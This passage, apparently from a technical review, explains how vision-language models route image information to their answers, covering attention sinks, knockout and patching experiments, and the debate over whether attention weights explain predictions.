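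where *x* is the token's state, *D* its length and $D_{\text{sink}}$ the set of sink dimensions. The denominator is the typical size of an entry, so an ordinary entry gives a value around 1. They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. At that threshold, a single entry out of 4,096 accounts for about 10% of the squared length of the whole vector (400/4,096). The rule doesn't use attention weights at all. When they plotted $\phi$ against attention, the image tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low values and one with high values.

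The image sinks lay mostly in the background. When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them, performance hardly changed, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. This is slightly at odds with Chen and colleagues' finding that removing a random half of the image tokens does little harm to performance. One possible reason is that FastV keeps all the tokens for the first two layers, where the text tokens may already receive much of the relevant image information.

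Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, argue that some image sinks are useful. They distinguish sinks that arise in the language model from those that come from the image encoder. The encoder gives most patches a vector with a norm below 60, but typically three to five patches per image get one above 100. Inside the language model, these high-norm patches have large values in different dimensions (982, 2494 and 3263) from the language model's own sinks, so a rule based on the latter's dimensions does not apply to them.

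Luo and colleagues found that an ordinary image token receives 0.15% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink from the language model and 1.13% for a sink from the encoder. These seem to be shares of the attention within the image rather than of total attention, since 576 tokens at 0.15% would already add up to 86%. The encoder's sinks also carry information about the image's content. For 300 pictures of cats, the words decoded from these sinks were strongly associated with cats, much more so than the words decoded from other patches. A model that received only the encoder's sinks did well on questions about a simple scene as a whole, while removing these sinks helped with questions about details in crowded pictures.

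*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), by contrast, reports that the language model gives little attention to the encoder's sinks, and that the image tokens it does use as sinks become sinks through its own processing. Before the first layer, those tokens already have almost the same vector in every picture, with a similarity above 0.95, which would explain why they carry so little information about any particular picture. Both papers find sinks that belong to the language model, but they disagree on whether the encoder's sinks also attract attention, and the answer may differ between models.

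Another way to find uninformative patches is to decode them. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the model's output matrix to the intermediate-layer states of image tokens, which gives the word each state is closest to producing. A patch showing a phone eventually decoded to "phone". Some background patches with high attention decoded to the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer. In the heads with the most image attention, these patches received a larger share of attention when the model named an object that was not in the picture than when it named a real one. This correlation may not be causal, because a model with no object to attend to might both attend to these patches by default and name an absent object.

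Sinks also vary with depth. In the maps shown in *SAGE* (2026), the early and final layers attend to nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. This is consistent with the concentration on evidence in layers 16 to 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. So an attention map from the last layer, though easy to extract, may be among the least informative.

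### From one answer token to the next

The results so far are averages or cover a single position, whereas Gupta and colleagues followed attention through the answer. They paired 938 photographs of fruit with randomly chosen arithmetic word problems and asked the models to answer in two sentences with fixed wording, the first naming the fruit and the second giving the number. Because the photograph and the problem are unrelated, it is clear which part of the input each answer needs. They tested LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion.

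Attention to the image peaked as the models named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked as they gave the number. Attention to the instruction was high at the start and rose again around the switch between tasks. The table shows the differences in the share of attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

| Model | Image: fruit's name compared with the words before it | Puzzle: number compared with the words before it | Instruction: task switch compared with fruit's name |
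|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | +0.063 | +0.009 | no figure |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.061 | +0.130 | +0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.048 | +0.095 | no figure |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.030 | +0.075 | +0.012 |

The image peak appears in all four models. The return to the instruction has weaker statistical support, with figures for only two models, and one of those is small. Attention to earlier answer tokens rises steadily in all the models, but some rise is expected as the answer gets longer.

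Gupta and colleagues tested whether attention to the image peaks at the fruit's name only because the name comes early in the answer. They kept the input the same but asked for the arithmetic first. Attention to the puzzle then peaked first, and attention to the image peaked later, at the fruit's name. In another test, they asked two questions about one chart, and attention to the image peaked at each answer. Earlier work had described attention to the image as fading while the model writes. These results suggest that it fades when the rest of the answer doesn't need the image, and can come back when it does.

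This behavior may come from the underlying language model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B is built on Qwen2-7B, a text-only model. Gupta and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B an arithmetic problem and a short sports report that did not name the sport. The model attended more to the report when naming the sport and more to the problem when giving the number.

This pattern doesn't always hold. In a harder task, a caption contradicts the picture about where things are, and the model has to state both versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the image when describing the picture and to the caption when describing the caption, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the text both times. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both versions right in 50.7% of cases, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 21.3%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that attention caused the gap. But accuracy improved when Gupta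 and colleagues increased attention to the right source as the model stated each version.

### Blocking attention at chosen steps

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the peaks matter by setting chosen attention weights to zero and looking at what the model wrote. The two ways of doing this can give quite different results.

Suppose the model has written "The fruit in the image is" and is about to name the fruit. Lazy blocking stops the current position from attending to the image by setting its attention weights to the image tokens to zero in every layer and head. But the current position can still get information about the fruit from the puzzle, the instruction and the first words of the answer. In LLaVA-OneVision these all come after the image, so their tokens have already had access to it. Total blocking also prevents this indirect access by zeroing the attention weights to the image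 from every later position, up to and including the current one.

These are the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. All blocks are total except where the table says otherwise.

| What the model could not attend to | When | Correct fruit | Gave an arithmetic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | | 64.9% | 83.9% |
| Image (lazy) | at the fruit's name | 33.4% | no figure |
| Image | at the fruit's name | 15.0% | no figure |
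| Image | in the words before the name | 70.9% | no figure |
| Instruction | at the task switch | 70.7% | 0.2% |
| Earlier answer tokens | throughout | 16.3% | 2.7% |
| First token of the prompt | throughout | 71.1% | 100% |

Blocking the image at the fruit's name removes most of the model's ability to name it, but blocking it during "The fruit in the image is" does no harm, so the timing of the peak is not just a coincidence. The gap between 33.4% and 15.0% suggests that text tokens already contained some information about the fruit.

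The other models don't all follow this order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B does, with accuracy falling from 65.3% to 46.7% under lazy blocking and to 28.5% under total blocking. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy was about the same under both (36.1% and 37.3%). Qwen's prompts put the image after the puzzle and the instruction, so fewer text tokens can collect information from it. In the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, lazy blocking was much worse, leaving accuracy at 6.4%, compared with 31.1% under total blocking. Gupta and colleagues explain that lazy blocking led to more answers that were bound to count as wrong, such as a word from the puzzle instead of a fruit. Accuracy after a block therefore depends on what the model writes instead, as well as on how much information it has lost.

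Several of the blocks in the table show a gain of about six points in fruit accuracy, which the blocking itself probably didn't cause. The instruction block applies only after the model has named the fruit, so it can't improve that word. Its gain must come from some other difference between the runs, perhaps in the scoring, and the similar gains from the other harmless blocks may have the same cause.

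Why does any accuracy remain when the image is completely out of reach? Gupta and colleagues describe four kinds of fallback answer.

Small models copy a noun from the puzzle into their answers. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B did this in 50 to 60% of its responses, with sentences such as "The fruit in the image is chairs."

A model can also fall back on its language prior and name a common fruit. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for 579 of the 938 photographs, although only 73 showed bananas. It was right on 139 photographs, 93 of which showed apples or bananas. Guessing common fruit could therefore account for most of the remaining 15% accuracy.

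In about 44% of samples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that there was nothing to see, with responses such as "not applicable as there is no image provided".

The Qwen models sometimes recovered because the block covers only one step, and they can attend to the image again at the next one. By then, the model may have to continue from an awkward beginning. In one case it described the fruit as "not oranges" but "a close-up of oranges". The grader, another AI model, counted such answers as correct, so part of Qwen's remaining accuracy comes from attending to the image a few words into the answer.

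Blocking the first token throughout the answer did no harm, even though it received 0.3 of the attention, whereas removing the first half of the system prompt had ruined LLaVA-1.5. The two experiments used different models and removed different numbers of tokens, but the method of removal may also matter. Gupta and colleagues' formula sets the blocked weights to zero after the softmax. Taken literally, this leaves the other weights unchanged, so a head that contributed almost nothing still contributes almost nothing. If the first token were removed before the softmax, its 0.3 would be shared among the other tokens, and each of their weights in that head would grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The model may therefore still need an attention sink, even if it doesn't need anything the first token contains.

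Blocking attention to the instruction has the most dramatic effect in the table. The model almost always stops after writing the fruit's name and a full stop, and the rate of arithmetic answers falls from 83.9% to 0.2%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it falls from 84.2% to 1.2%. When attention to the earlier answer tokens is blocked instead, the model can no longer continue its own sentence coherently and writes "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit".

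The arithmetic half of the experiment is seriously limited by low accuracy. Even without blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got only 3.8% of the puzzles right and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 3.7%. The puzzles need several steps of calculation, but the prescribed answer format leaves no room for working and the researchers cut answers off after 25 tokens. Blocking attention to the instruction therefore shows that the model needs the instruction to start the second task, but not how well it does the task. The blocking tables don't include a test in which the model cannot attend to the puzzle as it gives the number, and such a test could hardly have shown a drop in accuracy that was already near zero. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's largest attention peak in the data is on the puzzle, at 0.130 above the preceding words, even though 96% of its puzzle answers are wrong.

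## By what route does image information reach the answer?

The color of our bus can reach the answer by the two routes described in the first section. In the direct pathway, the color moves straight from the image tokens to the answer position. In the text-mediated pathway, it moves first to question tokens such as "bus", and then from those tokens to the answer position.

Attention from answer tokens to image tokens measures only the direct route, so it underestimates the image's influence whenever image information also reaches the answer through text tokens. The answer tokens could give the image no attention in any layer, and the answer could still be based entirely on the image. To find out which route a model uses, researchers intervene on the model and see how the answer changes.

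### Knockout and patching

An attention knockout forbids chosen positions to attend to chosen others. Researchers first run the model normally and record its answer. They then choose a set of source positions *S*, a group of targets *G* and a range of layers, and run the model again with the score of every connection between them set to minus infinity:

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \qquad \text{for } i \in S,\; j \in G .$$

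The softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero and, unlike the formula of Gupta and colleagues, redistributes the freed weight among the remaining targets. In the four-token example from the first section, the weights were 0.53 for the system prompt, 0.20 each for the image and the question, and 0.07 for the answer position itself. With the image blocked, the other three weights become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers test the direct pathway by blocking the last prompt position from attending to the image. They test the text-mediated pathway by blocking either the question from attending to the image or the last position from attending to the question.

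Causal patching replaces information while leaving all the connections in place. It needs two inputs with the same question but different answers, such as our red bus and an otherwise identical blue one. Researchers run the model on the blue bus and save the state of every position at every layer. They then run it on the red bus, but at a chosen layer they overwrite the states of one group of tokens with the saved ones from the blue run. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes to "blue", the later layers were taking the color from that group.

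The restoration score measures how far the answer moves by comparing the probability of "blue" in three runs: the normal run on the red bus ($p_0$), the normal run on the blue bus ($p_1$) and the patched run ($p_{\text{patch}}$).

$$\text{RS} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} .$$

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.02 for the red bus and 0.92 for the blue one. If patching raises the probability for the red bus to 0.47, the score is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model answers as if it had seen the blue bus.

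Repeating this at each layer shows where the information is at that depth. If the text-mediated pathway is in use, patching the image tokens affects the answer only in the early layers, before the color has moved to the question tokens. Patching the question tokens starts to affect the answer at about the depth where patching the image tokens stops. If the direct pathway is in use, patching the question tokens never affects the answer, and patching the image tokens does so until the color has reached the last position.

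### Two knockout studies that disagreed

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence that LLaVA-1.5 uses the direct pathway, taking information about an object directly from the object's image tokens in the middle to late layers. To locate this information, they replaced the image tokens on the object and their immediate neighbors, about 33 of the 576, with an average token. The model then got 87% of its previously correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens had no effect. They also wrote 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", started the model's reply with "It is a", and blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbors. Blocking in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its normal level, while blocking in the first ten layers had no effect.

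Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same family of models. They used six types of question about photographs from the GQA dataset and blocked connections in windows of nine layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the last position's access to the image hardly mattered. Blocking its access to the question lowered the probability of the right answer by up to about 30% for one question type. Blocking the question's access to the image had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers, and by a further 21% or so around layer 10 for four of the six types.

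When Zhang and colleagues separated the image tokens on the relevant objects from the other image tokens, the early drop came mostly from the other tokens and the later one from the object tokens. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the scene and then the details relevant to the question. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result. In its LLaVA experiments, blocking attention from all tokens after the image to an object's tokens hurt performance in the early to middle layers but had hardly any effect in the later ones.

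The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Neo and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the answer's probability. If the probability of "red" falls by 60%, from 0.90 to 0.36, "red" may still be the model's top answer. Even when Neo and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens in all layers, performance only fell to 0.67. The model must have reached most of its remaining correct answers by another route, through the text or through other image tokens that had picked up information about the object.

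Descriptions of whole images also seem to depend on the text. When *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image, the descriptions still reached an F1 score of 0.4 out of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall). Blocking the question tokens instead made the model fail completely, although the generated tokens could still attend to the image.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, looked for the transfer of image information into text without relying only on knockouts. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they averaged the states of the image tokens into one vector and those of the question tokens into another. They then estimated how much information about the answer was in both vectors, only in the image vector, only in the question vector, or available only by combining the two. Information found only in the image vector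 peaked in the earliest layers and then faded. By the last layer, about 82% of the total was found only in the question vector. This is what we would expect if the image information had moved into the text, but it does not mean that 82% of the evidence was linguistic, because the question tokens had been attending to the image all along.

Two results are reasons to give this analysis little weight, though. One of the six GQA question types has yes-or-no answers, which can carry at most one bit of information, yet the four estimates for it in LLaVA-1.5-7B add up to 13.6 bits. In the knockout experiment, Wu and colleagues blocked the question tokens from attending to the image in all layers. Those tokens could then contain nothing from the image, so their information about the answer should have dropped, but for one question type it rose by 9.5%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as compensation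 by the model, but it could also mean that the estimates, which depend on heavy compression and an assumption of normal distributions, don't measure what they are meant to.

### Different questions take different routes

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses causal patching to see which route image information takes when nothing is blocked. Most results are for Qwen3-VL-4B, with repeats on InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and larger versions of Qwen3-VL. The paper tests three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is in relation to another (spatial relations), and saying where an object is in the image (localization).

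Each task had a synthetic version, with one or two colored shapes on a white background, and a natural version, mostly with photographs. The two images in each synthetic pair differed only in the property in question, such as the shape or its position. For the natural relations and localization tasks, the second image was a mirror image of the first, which swaps "left" and "right". The experiments included only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

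The simplest test replaced the states of all the question tokens, in every layer, with the states computed for the other image. The question tokens then carried information about one image and the image tokens about another, so the answer showed which set of tokens the model followed. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the image information in the question tokens.

| Task | Images | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
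|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Spatial relations | Natural | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Natural | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Recognition almost always used the direct pathway, while spatial relations mostly used the text-mediated one. The layer-by-layer results also fit this pattern. Patching the question tokens had no effect on recognition at any layer. For spatial relations, the effect of patching moved from the image tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers, and then to the last position.

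Localization switched from the direct pathway on shapes to the text-mediated one on natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model may have to find the right one before it can give that object's location. The synthetic images contain only one shape, so the model could answer without using the shape's name. That seems plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways, including how the pairs were made, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. LLaVA-1.5 is an exception because it used the text-mediated pathway for localization on both kinds of image.

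Listing the possible answers in the prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues told the model to answer only with "circle", "square", "star" or "triangle", patching the question tokens began to change the answers in recognition too. Accuracy on the shapes was 100% with and without the list, so difficulty does not explain the change in route. Listing the answers did not change the main route for the other two tasks. Neither did rewording the questions, for instance asking where an object is "located", so the form of the task seems to matter rather than the exact words.

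A plausible explanation is that a listed option gives the model a place to store what it finds in the image. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) found something similar with videos in *From Vision to Language*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B to choose between two Italian descriptions of a video and blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the frames. The models took up visual information mainly at the two descriptions and much less at the instruction to choose one.

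These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object was. Salazar and colleagues reused those questions for their natural recognition task and found the direct pathway. Zhang and colleagues used six question types. Three offer two answers to choose from, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and most of the others involve comparing objects or locating them in photographs. These conditions are similar to those in which text mediation is strong.

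### What happens when a route is blocked

Patching shows which route the model normally uses, and the knockouts in the same paper show whether it needs that route. The table gives the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in percentage points, when Salazar and colleagues blocked one set of connections in all layers.

| Task | Images | Last position cannot attend to image | Question cannot attend to image | Last position cannot attend to question |
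|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching showed that recognition depends almost entirely on the direct pathway, even though the pathway appears to do nothing if we look only at this table. Salazar and colleagues explain this as fallback routing, in which the model gets image information through the text when it can't get it directly.

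One experiment tested whether the question tokens contain enough information to name the object. It replaced the picture with random noise and gave the question tokens the states they had in a run with the real picture. The model then named the right object in 82% of the natural recognition examples and in all the synthetic ones. So the question tokens do contain the object's identity, although the model doesn't use that information when the image tokens also provide it.

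Scoring can greatly affect the results of such tests, as synthetic localization shows. The patched model's top answer was "center" for 399 of 400 noise images, and the restoration score was only 0.08. But when the scoring allowed only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", the correct answer ranked first every time. Even with the real pictures, the model's top answer was "center" for 184 of the 400, so its 100% accuracy on this task depends on the same restriction.

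The noise test shows that the text can carry the answer, but not that it did so in the knockout. Salazar and colleagues did not block the prompt's chat-format tokens, such as the markers that begin the assistant's turn. Some of these tokens come after the question and can attend to the image. The researchers mention them as a possible reason why blocking the last position from the question has so little effect. The same tokens could explain why blocking that position from the image also has so little effect.

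LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this pattern less well. When its question tokens could not attend to the image, its accuracy at recognizing shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. The last position could still attend to the image but apparently could not use it. This seems to conflict with the patching results, which were broadly the same for LLaVA as for Qwen and had recognition using the direct pathway. Perhaps question tokens that have never had access to an image end up in such unusual states that they disrupt the answer, or LLaVA's direct pathway may need some preparation in the text. Either way, the fallback in this model seems to work much better in one direction than in the other, which may be part of why Zhang and colleagues, who also used LLaVA, saw such large effects.

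Routes also differ between models trained to control robots. In *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026), blocking each model's access to the image while it generated actions cut π0.5's success rate on one group of tasks from 98.5% to zero, but OpenVLA's only from 75.5% to 44%.

A knockout with no effect shows that the model can do equally well on average without the blocked connections. The model may still use those connections normally, and the blocked tokens may still contain useful information. Individual answers may also have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Small samples can also miss rare changes. If none of 100 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

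Blocking a single position leaves indirect routes open, as with the lazy blocking by Gupta and colleagues. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, call the tokens on such routes relay tokens. In their prompts, an instruction to answer yes or no follows the question. Its words are among the relay tokens because they have already taken in some of the question's content. They therefore take a drop in accuracy to measure the contribution of one direct connection, not of the whole question.

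### Putting the question first

Abhinandan and colleagues also tested putting the question before the image. The causal mask then prevents the question tokens from attending to the image, so they cannot carry its information to the answer. The researchers blocked the answer position in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, on 250 yes-or-no examples. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

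| Answer position cannot attend to | Image first, then question | Question first, then image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| Image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text of the same length | −0.8 | +0.4 |

With the usual order, image first, the answer depended on its connection to the question and not on its connection to the image. With the question first, this reversed. The model got only 58.8% and 57.6% of these examples right without any blocking, and guessing would give about 50%, so blocking could not lower accuracy much. But we would expect the reversal from the causal mask.

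Putting the question first lets the image tokens attend to it, and their states did change with the question, but the model still did worse overall. On NaturalBench, which counts a group of four image-question pairs as correct only if all four answers are right, it scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the question last.

To see why, Abhinandan and colleagues looked at 150 examples that the model got right with the question last and wrong with it first. In the wrong runs, attention from the answer position to the image peaked at 0.237, compared with 0.094 in the right runs. Attention to the question was less than half as high as in the right runs. They conclude that the model failed because it hardly attended to the question, which was hundreds of tokens away. Judged by image attention alone, the wrong runs would have seemed better grounded in the image.

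Stating the question before and after the image brought the score back to 35.0%. On Winoground, a harder test of how words and pictures match, the score was 37.5% with the repeated question and 31.8% with the question only after the image. The gain varies between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repeating the question recovered only about half of the drop in score on NaturalBench.

### Answers that describe the image as they go

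Most of these experiments stop at the first word of the answer. In a longer answer, the model can write down what it finds in the image, and later tokens can attend to that text. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested whether this makes Qwen2.5-VL-32B need the image less. They blocked attention to the image from a chosen answer token onward but kept the states the model had already computed.

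On counting questions, when the model gave a short answer, blocking its attention to the image while it answered caused no measurable loss of accuracy, provided that the question tokens had been able to attend to the image. When the model reasoned step by step, the same block did reduce accuracy. On one set of 50 synthetic scenes, blocking attention from the start lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on technical settings. Blocking it after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as large a loss as blocking it after the first token, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss.

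The loss disappeared when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason but made the model begin with "Answer:", so the instruction alone was not enough to cause the loss. The same contrast between short and step-by-step answers appeared with photographs from TallyQA, a counting benchmark. There, the model depended on the image for longer when it reasoned, but its answers were no more accurate.

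They then supplied some of the information as text. To count the blue objects in a scene, the model needs their colors. When the prompt listed every object with its color, shape and position, but not the count, cutting off the image had no measurable effect. Cutting off the image still hurt performance when the list omitted the colors or when the prompt contained unrelated text of the same length instead. So the full list helped because it contained the relevant information, not just because it gave the model more text to attend to.

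A correct earlier answer does not always help the model with the next one. In another test, the model first had to say which quarter of the picture contained the only red triangle, and then how many blue objects were in that quarter. Osaka and colleagues set the wording of the first reply themselves. When the reply was only "lower right", the model still needed the image for the second question. When it also listed the objects with their colors, the loss was close to zero. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not help.

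The effect of cutting off the image also depended on whether the question tokens could attend to it. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer after a question that could attend to the image and after one that could not, and then cut off the image. When those 64 tokens came from a normal run, the cutoff lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% in the first case and from 80% to 66% in the second. Two runs with the same words can therefore depend on the image to different degrees, because the model's internal states for those words differ.

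In one experiment, the image was cut off at a different point in each answer, depending on what the model had written so far. Cutting it off just before the model wrote the first color it needed lowered the score by 16.7 points. Once the model had written enough to work out the count, cutting off the image had no measurable effect.

A drop in accuracy could simply mean that the knockout disrupted the model, so Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from a recolored scene that had a different correct count. They left the states of the question and the partial answer unchanged. This replacement moved the model's answers towards the recolored scene's count when made before the model had written the colors, but had no measurable effect when made afterwards. Replacing the image states with an identical copy changed nothing, and recoloring an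 irrelevant object lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error. So before the model wrote the colors, it was responding to the content of the image, not just to the disturbance.

Earlier answer tokens can thus also be part of the text-mediated pathway. If a model has written "a blue square" and later attends to those words to count the blue objects, it is attending to text that carries information from the image. This is another reason not to assume that a model uses the image less when its attention to generated text rises.

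It is less clear whether the model stops relying on the image because it has written the colors down. By that point, it has also processed the scene for longer and may already have computed a count. The before-and-after tests cover only synthetic scenes and one model. Osaka and colleagues found the same contrast between short and step-by-step answers in InternVL3-14B, and the same benefit from an earlier reply that names the colors. But when they added descriptions to the two-question task, helpful and unhelpful descriptions gave similar results.

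## What do attention weights show about the evidence a model used?

Suppose an attention map of our photograph is bright on the bus just before the model writes "red". Does this show that the model answered "red" because of those patches? Researchers debated questions of this kind in 2019, using text models much simpler than today's, and much of what they found still applies.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

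Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested small models that classified texts or answered questions about them. A recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, produced one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, which the model used to predict, for example, whether a film review was positive. They argued that if the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

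To check the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input) and by leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted). They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had a tau of about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts, all the values were below 0.15. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

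They also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, attention was highest on the word "waste". A very different set of weights, highest on "was", gave almost the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the answer and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

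Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the rankings convincing but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, and left the rest of the model unchanged. But a model learns to compute its weights and use them together, so it would not have produced the hand-set ones. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single number, so many weightings will give nearly the same result.

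Their own tests began with a simple baseline, in which every word had the same weight. On news topics, the F1 score barely moved (0.964 with learned attention, 0.960 without), so these data can't show whether attention explains anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained a complete second model *a* to imitate the original model *b* while attending elsewhere, with the loss

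$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b),$$

where TVD is the total variation distance between the two predictions, $\alpha$ is a model's attention distribution and $\lambda$ sets how hard the loss pushes the attention distributions apart. This worked. On film reviews, the second model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. So the alternatives exist even under the stricter rules, although they were less extreme than the hand-set ones.

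Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this model too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
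| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the most on three of the four tasks and were practically tied on the fourth, anemia. The imitating model's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. So the original weights contain information about which words matter, even if the model could have reached the same predictions with different weights.

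The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did. They think attention can provide a plausible explanation, but warn that their own results should worry anyone hoping for a single faithful one. Jain and Wallace concede that several explanations may be valid at once, and that gradients are not ground truth for importance either.

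Two later papers took the skeptical side. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention, when saliency methods are designed to produce them for the input. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran the kind of human study that Wiegreffe and Pinter had called for. On tasks where attention agrees well with feature importance, they tested whether attention maps increased people's trust in and reliance on a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. But people may trust a map that is wrong, so trust is a poor guide to faithfulness.

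### What carries over to vision-language models

Jain and Wallace did not test models that generate text. A vision-language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so it may be harder than with a film-review classifier to find very different attention weights that leave the output unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights had more effect on the questions about news articles, which have more possible answers.

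The poor agreement between attention weights and other measures carries over better to vision-language models, because they share its probable cause. Jain and Wallace suspected that the agreement was poor because the recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer. When they replaced that network with an encoder that processed each word separately, tau between the attention weights and the gradients rose to 0.65–0.81 on the classification tasks. A vision-language model also mixes information between its tokens, over dozens of layers, before a late layer attends to them.

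Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-set weights also applies to attention knockouts, which impose a pattern that never occurred in the model's training. Their imitating model also reveals a risk with attention losses, because it shows that training can change attention a lot while barely changing the predictions.

### Weight is not contribution

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, and the length of those vectors matters as much as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position *i* as

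$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O ,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They propose to measure each token's contribution by the length of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of by $a_{ij}$ alone.

| Target | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
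| Patch on the bus | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

In this made-up example, the sink has six times the patch's attention weight but adds less than a third as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a text model from 2018. BERT gives very high weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors it adds from that token are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the two factors largely cancel for separators. This supports the idea that a head attends to such tokens when it has nothing to add. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, not by lowering their weights, so the weights alone don't show this reduction.

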